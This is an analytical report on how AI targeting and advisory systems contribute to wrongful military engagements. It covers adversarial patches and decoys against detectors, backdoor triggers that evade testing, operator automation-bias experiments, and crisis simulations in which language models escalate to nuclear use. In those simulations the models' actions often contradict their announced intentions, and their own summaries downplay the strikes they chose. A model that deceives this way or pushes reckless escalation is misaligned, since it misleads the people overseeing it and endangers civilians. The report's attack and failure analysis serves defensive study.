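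More recently, Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate, and it concerns missed targets. Breaking Defense (2025) and TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* cover newer Air Force trials of software that plans attacks. The software worked about 400 times as fast as people, but some of its plans were wrong.

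### Eight Marines and a detector

The Air Force program failed when conditions changed on their own, but an opponent can also change them deliberately. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, saw this happen with a detector meant to warn infantry squads of approaching people. Scharre recounts this in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), drawing on the recollections of DARPA official Phil Root, and Hauptman retold it for Task & Purpose in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023).

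Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. A human sentry would have seen through these tricks at once, but according to Scharre, the system had learned to detect only people walking.

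Eight attempts are too few to establish a detection rate. A detector that caught 30 per cent of people in disguise would still miss eight in a row about 6 per cent of the time, if the attempts were independent. The press accounts don't identify the model or describe how well it detected Marines who walked up normally. The date is also uncertain, as Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) notes. DARPA told the site that this was an early prototype from its Squad X programme and that the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment", but its statement contained no numbers. Scharre said the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

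The detector's failures to spot the Marines were false negatives, which could contribute to a wrongful engagement mainly if an armed force used a similar detector to count civilians near a target. Software that recognises only walking people might miss someone crouching behind a wall or carrying a mattress.

### Printed patches outside the laboratory

A cardboard box costs almost nothing and requires no knowledge of the software. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research organisation RAND, argued that an enemy would often do better with simple methods of this sort than with adversarial examples. The report considered an enemy hiding a valuable object from a force that searches with cameras, synthetic-aperture radar and intercepted communications, and it examined attacks on each. It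 concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

To test the cameras, researchers drove a Jeep around a remote desert site with printed patches attached to it or lying along its route, while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed the patches with complete knowledge of the three target detectors. When they pasted the patches into images digitally, detection rates dropped almost to zero. In the field, the patches could still make a detector identify the Jeep as two objects from 100 feet, but above roughly that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields to fool sensors at realistic military distances. One detector, trained on satellite images of built-up areas, often misidentified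 the Jeep as a building, though apparently not because of the patches.

In the radar test, which was a simulation, adding a corner reflector to each vehicle cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, and retraining on such images restored it to 56. The reflectors also create conspicuous bright spots that might prompt someone to send a camera to check. However, the retraining result applies to a reflector at the centre of the vehicle and may not hold for positions calculated to mislead a particular classifier, like those in the later simulation by Lemeire and colleagues.

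RAND's most direct comparison of sophisticated and simple deception used recordings of Mandarin speakers. Software identified the speaker correctly 82 per cent of the time on average. A well-known adversarial attack lowered this to 70 per cent, while adding static lowered it to 56 per cent and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent. The comparison favours the simple methods, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. The attack was more dangerous when used against transcription software, which transcribed an altered recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although a listener could hear no difference in the recording. The attack stopped working when the researchers played the recording into a microphone and transmitted it by radio.

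Zhang and colleagues also argue for sensor fusion, since a printed patch would not fool a radar or a system that intercepts radio messages. They did not test this, and they warn that a simple majority vote among sensors can fail. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time. RAND recommends fusion software that keeps one continuous history for each object, even when its label changes.

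### Cheap weapons and false identification

The RAND study considered only hiding. It left decoys and other ways of causing false positives to future work, citing limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. So the finding doesn't cover an enemy who wants a civilian lorry to look like a missile launcher, and part of the reasoning behind it may favour that enemy.

The team calculated that, at 30 frames per second, even a patch that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would fail once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to build a track. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is doubtful when those frames show the same patch from almost the same angle. Software that can build a track from one correct detection in 100 frames might also build a false track from one false detection in 100.

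RAND also expects that an attack will work only once if the defender discovers it, because engineers can quickly retrain the model. Patches are therefore a poor way to hide a launcher for a whole campaign, but retraining offers little protection against an enemy who needs to cause only one strike on a hospital.

RAND's own evidence gives reason to question the claim that attackers need a great deal of knowledge. In a laboratory experiment, its team attacked a simple classifier that correctly identified 73 per cent of small photographs when not under attack.

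| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker, who trained a substitute model on his own data, made the classifier err more than four times in five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the photographs may have been so uniform that any substitute model resembled the original. Military images vary more, and an enemy would have to collect and label his own. But the study predates the spread of weapons built on cheap, widely available models. If a drone's developer starts from a detector that anyone can download, an enemy can download it too and begin with nearly as much knowledge as the best-informed attackers in the study.

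The objection about distance is also weaker for small attack drones. A reconnaissance aircraft may watch from many kilometres away, but a drone that crashes into its target must come within the 30 metres at which RAND's patches had an effect. Many such drones carry a single camera, with no second sensor to check it against. At that distance, however, the drone has usually already chosen its target, so a patch would more probably make it miss than attack someone else. The risk of a wrongful engagement would be greater if the drone could choose a new target during its final approach.

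### DARPA's defences and its attack team

DARPA (2019) announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences that would not depend on knowing the attack in advance. Its public products include a library of attacks and defences, a benchmark dataset, training materials and a virtual testbed called Armory. According to DARPA (2021), Armory lets researchers test a defence against known attacks and repeat the test in altered scenarios.

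GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes DARPA official Matt Turek as saying that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns, and had passed some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. This is the funder's own assessment, and the transfer doesn't show that any weapon in service uses these defenses or resists attack better because of them.

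The successor effort, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), attacks complete military systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA justifies it by saying that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. DARPA agrees with RAND that the laboratory results prove little, but it treats the lack of operational evidence as a reason to test rather than a sign of low risk.

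SABER is forming a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, with specialists in cyber intrusion and physical deception. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists the intended targets as a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The team must consider effects on several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about the system, which would test RAND's claims about sensor fusion and attackers' knowledge under more realistic conditions. AFCEA, an association for defence electronics, reports that four months of planning will be followed by four exercises over nine months, including repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. As of October 2026, DARPA appears to have published no results.

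### What testing can't cover

Even a well-funded test programme can examine only a small share of what a weapon might encounter. Combining 20 types of vehicle, 10 kinds of terrain, 5 kinds of weather, 4 levels of light, 12 viewing angles and 6 distances gives 288,000 combinations, and 100 images of each would come to nearly 29 million. If a system makes no false identification in 300 randomly chosen trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 per cent, but only for conditions like those they sampled.

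Those conditions change. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, describes how performance can gradually decline as landscapes change or dirt builds up on a sensor. An update to the sensor's software can also shift the data. Models can't reliably recognise when an input lies outside their training data, so the system may give no warning that its test results no longer apply. A test can also evaluate a detector at the wrong setting for its mission. The committee notes that a surveillance mission may need a detector that misses very little, while a targeting mission may need one that raises few false alarms. A good score at the first setting is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate at the second.

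An enemy can add to the problem with a *backdoor* attack, planting examples in the training data that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a chosen trigger. The model performs normally in every test that lacks the trigger. Testers can't try every trigger, since even a black-and-white sticker of 10 by 10 squares has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. The committee calls testing against all possible triggers intractable, and says the Air Force can't test for every potential cyber breach either.

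It agrees with RAND that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against a protected system. But it adds that an enemy can develop an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it, or manipulate the surroundings without any access to the model. Defences prepared against known attacks don't work against new ones, and making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance. Keeping spare models in reserve, an option the committee raises, can also reduce performance. When RAND split its training data among three models, each scored 10 to 12 per cent under attack, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data.

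The committee mainly recommends limiting what an enemy can access and monitoring the system while it operates. Testers can simulate a backdoor attack and check whether the monitor detects the drop in performance. Such a monitor is better at detecting a general decline than a single well-timed false identification, which may barely change average performance. In that case, someone would have to notice the error before the weapon is fired, and the committee found that the effect of adversarial attacks on people working with AI "has not been well understood".

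## Experiments on operators and language models given false information

When software misidentifies a target, the operator or staff officer receiving its output may still catch the error. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how well people do this by giving them wrong advice directly, without deceiving any sensor. Their results therefore apply whether an enemy caused the error or the model made it on its own. Planning software and language models now also do some of the work between identification and decision. The best-documented tests of these systems measure whether their plans would work and how aggressive their choices are, rather than how well they catch errors.

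### Simulated drone strikes with a random adviser

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 students and 423 adults recruited online to decide whether to fire on buildings. Participants saw eight aerial photographs in succession, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol marking the place as occupied by enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and say how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew. Each participant did this 12 times.

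The robot gave random advice, contradicting the participant in half of the rounds regardless of who was right. It introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told the participants that its advice was random or whether their answers had been correct.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
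| Reversed their choice to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement with the robot, the adults who took part online did worse than chance. The robot's agreement also misled participants, raising their confidence by about 16 points out of 100 even though it was random and gave them no information. Fusion software makes the same mistake when it counts a second spoofed sensor as fresh evidence.

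Participants gave some weight to their own memory. Students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The robot's appearance mattered little. Online adults changed their identification 67.9 per cent of the time with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a plain device that displayed its advice in a text box. The robot's perceived competence mattered more. On a five-point scale, the online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 and their own at 2.85, and those who saw a larger gap changed their identification more often.

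Whether this is automation bias depends on what the participants could have known. Someone who remembers the symbol correctly 70 per cent of the time, and believes a machine gets it right 90 per cent of the time, should change their answer when the machine disagrees. The robot had told participants it was programmed to process such images, and they weren't shown whether its answers were right. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can't recognise a useless adviser without feedback than that they ignore evidence in front of them. Drone operators may be in a similar position if they seldom learn who was in a building they hit.

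In both groups, people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies. If soldiers behaved the same way, false advice would stop a justified strike more often than it caused a wrongful one. But Holbrook and colleagues first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, which may have made them more wary of killing civilians. An air-defence crew that believes it is under attack also fears being hit. The researchers say their task does not resemble real military target identification. It tested memory for a symbol, so participants could not look at the building again, as an analyst with recorded video can.

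### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft in pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could check it against the picture and change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and decided at random whether the advice was correct.

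Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes changes for the better, so it isn't a rate of automation bias. With other factors held constant, the chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The differences are modest, and few respondents were near the top of the scale of AI background. Only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

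Skill at the task had an effect of similar size. People who had misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answer after an algorithm's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

Because members of the public may not respond as soldiers would, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to expose bad advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with machine advice, against 9.0 per cent for the public respondents. The machine's advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so the risk of switching to a wrong answer after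 wrong advice was about twice these figures. A statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI put that risk at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public respondents.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education in AI explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their comparison, neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score predicted the error. The public group identified only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. Many of the public respondents may not have understood the task or tried to do it well. The public group also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

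Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them readier to accept good advice. But the number of rounds in this analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with machine advice, so the analysis may include rounds in which the machine confirmed a correct first answer and there was nothing to reject. If so, the true rate of rejecting good advice would be lower.

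Cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. (The paper's tables give overall rates about twice as high as its text, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures.) Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-placed trust, but in the experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other. Relying on a system's test record is normally sensible, but it would help an enemy who had found a way to deceive a system with an excellent record.

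The rate of automation bias understates how many machine errors go uncaught, because it leaves out people who would have made the same error unaided. If the machine gave cadets wrong advice 100 times, then judging by their practice scores, they would have chosen the same wrong answer unaided about 23 times, and the advice would lead them to it roughly another seven or eight times. About 30 of the 100 errors would go uncaught. For the public group, the figure would be around 66. These are rough estimates, and more errors would probably go uncaught in the field, because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features.

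Cadets are easier to persuade when they have no picture to check the advice against. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation, then decide how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a dilemma. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths by sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human moved towards that option. Nearly all of them moved again when the adviser then recommended protecting civilians. The advice contained no false facts and the dilemma had no correct answer, so the study tested moral persuasion, not error detection. The results suggest that the cadets gave a machine's opinion about as much weight as a person's.

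### Warnings, delays and rare errors

A common suggestion is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, and did much worse when an AI tool gave them a wrong answer. It cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide first and receive the AI's view as a second opinion. But the participants in the drone and aircraft experiments had all decided first, and in the drone experiments most disagreements still ended with the person switching to the machine's answer. Those experiments don't rule out a benefit from deciding first, because none of them included a comparison group that saw the advice first.

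Telling people that the system could be wrong had little immediate effect in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified images by their proportion of dark and light cells, with help from a simulated system that was always wrong about images with 60 per cent dark cells. They misclassified 4 per cent of those images without the system, 35 per cent with the system but no warning, and 32 per cent with both the system and a warning. The warning made more difference in the second phase, when the error rate was 24 per cent without it and 15 per cent with it. In the nine-country survey, describing an algorithm as still in testing also had little effect, lowering the share of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

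Holbrook and colleagues propose stronger measures, such as a compulsory pause for reflection before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals, but they did not test the measures on targeting decisions. A compulsory pause would be hard to impose on an air-defence crew with a missile approaching.

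No participant's decision in these experiments could kill anyone, and it isn't clear whether this makes the results overstate or understate how much people trust machines in combat. The face-matching researchers think that people may agree with a machine more readily when mistakes have no consequences for them. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress and mental effort make people trust machines more. If so, excessive trust would be a worse problem in combat.

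How often the machine errs probably matters too. In the drone and aircraft experiments its advice was no better than chance, and no force would knowingly field a system that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system make 1,000 correct identifications has good reason to accept the next one, and may have stopped looking for mistakes. Experiments with random advice could therefore understate the risk from a reliable system that an enemy deceives once.

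### Attack plans in the Air Force's DASH trials

Software can also write the plan of attack. The US Air Force tested this in trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software and human staff each drew up *courses of action*, the options a commander chooses from.

Accounts of the second trial, DASH-2, differ in tone. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* states that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, and was about as accurate as they were. According to Breaking Defense, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all the plans would work and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. TWZ contrasted his caution with the "unbridled enthusiasm" of a press release from a few days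 earlier.

Both accounts may be accurate, because software can match people and still produce many bad plans. The Air Force says that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent, which implies that 30 per cent of its actual recommendations were invalid. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30 per cent of 6,000 solutions were invalid, staff would have 1,800 bad ones to find. A person who tried to read all 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, staff would have to let software narrow the list, and would then check only the plans it ranked highly.

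According to the U.S. Air Force, people in the third trial, DASH-3, typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and only 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard. This compares the best tool with typical human performance and does not show how the weaker tools did. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes an official statement that the team "didn't observe hallucinations".

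These trials provide little evidence about language models in particular, because "AI algorithms", the term Breaking Defense uses, can also mean conventional planning software. A high score for viability also doesn't show that a plan would avoid a wrongful engagement. The factors the Air Force lists include risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. A plan could satisfy all of them and still send aircraft to attack a bus that an earlier step had mislabelled as a missile launcher.

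### Invented facts and risky choices

Language models can contribute to a wrongful engagement by inventing facts or by recommending an attack that poses too great a risk to innocent people, and the two errors call for different tests. Suppose a model summarises an intercepted phone call in which a man orders spare parts. If the summary says that he ordered rocket parts, a linguist can find the error by listening to the recording. If the summary is accurate and adds that the man is probably a mechanic, a model might still recommend killing him because he could be supplying the enemy. Every fact in that recommendation may be true, so comparing it with the recording would reveal no error. Someone would have to judge whether the risk to an innocent man was acceptable.

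A model can pass one test and fail the other. A model that never invents anything can still recommend reckless attacks, and a cautious model can still give an invented statement to a commander who acts on it in good faith. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucination concerns invention. Crisis simulations, in which language models play national leaders, mainly concern risky choices, because the game supplies the facts.

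Payne of King's College London summarises two early simulations, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. The models also responded strongly to how the scenario was framed and did not adjust meaningfully to different kinds of opponent. Payne criticises such studies for relying mostly on single decisions or simplified payoffs, which leave no room for reputation or learning.

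### Nuclear crises played by three newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included tests of an alliance, competition for resources, fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed.

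The models chose from 30 options described in words. They did not see the scores Payne gave these options, which ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached a given level at some point in a game. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so each time represents about seven percentage points.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
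|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose the all-out war recorded in the bottom row. The simulation included random accidents that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and this happened both times GPT-5.2 reached 1,000. It had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. It did so once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

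Eight of the options were concessions of varying size, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than surrender, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, because every game had a winner, so a model trying to win had little reason to concede.

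Small changes in the scenario had large effects. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other differences between the scenarios. Even so, an armed force that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have judged it passive.

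Some of the worst outcomes for the models came from confident misjudgements based on accurate information. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude wrote that this might be a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still forecast that it would only threaten. Both models had a correct record of their opponent's behaviour but drew the wrong conclusion about its intentions, much as a crew might misjudge the intentions of an aircraft whose course and speed it has measured accurately.

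The accidents in the games come closest to testing how the models respond to false information. When one occurred, the opponent saw a real attack but had no information showing that it was unintended. The models also faced deception, since Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their announcements only 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini's 50 per cent. But the games included nothing like a false target report that a model could have exposed by checking another source, so they can't be used to estimate how often a language model would detect that a supposed missile launcher was a lorry.

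Twenty-one games between three models are also too few to establish how language models in general behave, and the companies have since released newer models. No people played the same games, so the results don't show whether humans would have been more restrained. The early studies used other models and scenarios and also found a tendency to escalate, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to Payne's design. None of this shows how a model would behave as an adviser instructed to inform a commander rather than to win a game.

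An adviser's wording could also weaken the human check on it. GPT-5.2 had described its expanded nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets" before the accident turned it into all-out war. Across the tournament, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 2,400 per turn. A commander with a few minutes to decide would probably read a summary, and might approve the "limited" option without learning that it involved multiple nuclear strikes.

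## Investigated accidents, 1982 to 2026

Accident inquiries can sometimes show how crews behave when they are afraid and short of time, which the experiments above couldn't. Warships and missile batteries record much of their data, so after a shootdown investigators can often reconstruct what the sensor measured, what the software calculated and what the crew believed.

Inquiries reveal much less about how often such errors happen, because investigated accidents are not a random sample. Armed forces tend to investigate when they have hit their own side or an ally, or when an airliner crashes, as Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 did in 2024. They are less likely to investigate when a drone crew mistakes a family's car for a launcher, and a false track that a crew ignores leaves no wreckage to investigate. The force that fired often runs the inquiry and decides what to publish.

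Enemy deception rarely appears in the published record of these cases. People tried to fool a sensor in only the first two, and they did so to protect a ship, not to provoke a wrongful shot.

### Decoys that moved the harm

Chaff is a cloud of thin metal-coated fibres that reflects radar strongly enough to pass for a ship. A warship under attack fires it to draw the incoming missile away. A missile that flies through the cloud still has a working seeker and may find another target on the far side.

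Chaff fired to protect another ship is the usual explanation for the loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that Britain had requisitioned for the Falklands War. On 25 May 1982 two Argentine jets fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. The pilots aimed at radar echoes and did not know which ships they had found. An Exocet flies most of the way on a course set at launch, then switches on a small radar and homes in on an echo. The frigate HMS *Ambuscade* fired chaff, which reportedly drew the attack away from her and towards the *Atlantic Conveyor*. The container ship had no chaff of her own. Accounts differ on whether one missile or both hit her. Twelve men died, and the ship's cargo of helicopters burned. The diversion is inferred from positions and timings, since nobody could recover what the missiles' radars had detected.

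The attack on the *Atlantic Conveyor* was not a wrongful engagement, because Argentina would have chosen to attack a ship full of British helicopters. But the seeker would have homed in on a hospital ship in the same way. Nobody could have corrected the error after launch, so the last chance to protect the ship was the earlier decision about where to station her.

In the second case, on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Silkworm missiles towards the battleship USS *Missouri*, which launched chaff to decoy them. The frigate USS *Jarrett* was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode. Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, designed to destroy missiles in the last seconds before they hit. According to the Pentagon's later study of depleted uranium in the Gulf War, the gun locked onto the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. The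 study records no injuries.

The radar had correctly detected something that reflected its pulses. The software classified it as a threat, and the gun could fire without a person identifying the target. The *Jarrett*'s crew could have prevented the burst by taking the gun out of automatic mode, but that would have slowed the ship's last defence while missiles were in the air.

### Correct data, misread aboard USS *Vincennes*

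On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system that showed the airliner climbing steadily within its assigned air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. Yet crew members had told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and sending a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

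The false code was probably a genuine transponder reply from another aircraft, which the operator attributed to the airliner. To query an aircraft, an operator placed an electronic window over its position, and the equipment displayed any reply from inside that window. According to the inquiry, the operator left the window over Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Military aircraft also used the airfield there, so the reply may have come from a fighter on the ground.

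The reported descent is harder to explain. Fogarty's inquiry attributed it to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the information to that expectation. A rival explanation is that the crew checked the wrong track number. Two ships had given the airliner different numbers. The shared system kept one and later assigned the other to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate figures for the wrong aircraft. Either mistake was hard to notice because the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

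Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. During that time an officer suggested it might be a commercial flight. The ship sent radio warnings, many of them on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry and argued that the crew's mistakes had not been decisive, because the aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, kept approaching and didn't answer. If Crowe was right, a better display alone might not have saved the airliner. Rogers would also have needed evidence that the aircraft was civilian, such as a timetable corrected for the flight's delayed departure.

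### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

US Army Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The better documented case is the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which shared information with US Army investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder.

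The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. As far as the summary shows, the radar's measurements were accurate. The software compared the flight path with programmed criteria for an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and found a match. A symbol on the crew's display indicated that such a missile was coming straight at them.

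The battery then queried the track with its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which checks for a reply from a friendly transponder, and received none. Its crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

Several precautions could have prevented the shot.

| Precaution | Why it failed |
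|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending jet could match them |
| Encrypted IFF code | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault |
| Unencrypted IFF code, used by all coalition aircraft | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Procedures for flying without IFF | The Tornado's crew didn't know that theirs had failed |
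| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Flight routes | The planners had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach |

Some of these precautions depended on each other. The software counted a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the lack of a reply from the Tornado helped to produce the threatening symbol and then seemed to confirm it. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason for the missing reply, because some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. If so, the fault may also have disabled the unencrypted code, in which case loading the missing codes would not have saved the aircraft. The board still concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more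 likely. McCarthy, who analysed the shootdown in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the transponder fault as presumed. The evidence for it is indirect. Ground crew had tested the encrypted code successfully before take-off, but investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the flight.

The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the crew's instructors had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on false alarms or the weapons Iraq was known to have. The case differs somewhat from the automation bias in the experiments, because nothing in front of the crew contradicted the symbol. The contrary evidence was in the wider picture of friendly flights,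 which the battery couldn't see properly.

American and British investigators emphasized different causes. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command said the transponder's failure caused the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. It found no negligence by the crew, and the Army disciplined nobody. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, most of which concerned the Patriot's software, rules, training and communications. The British list is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will occasionally fail.

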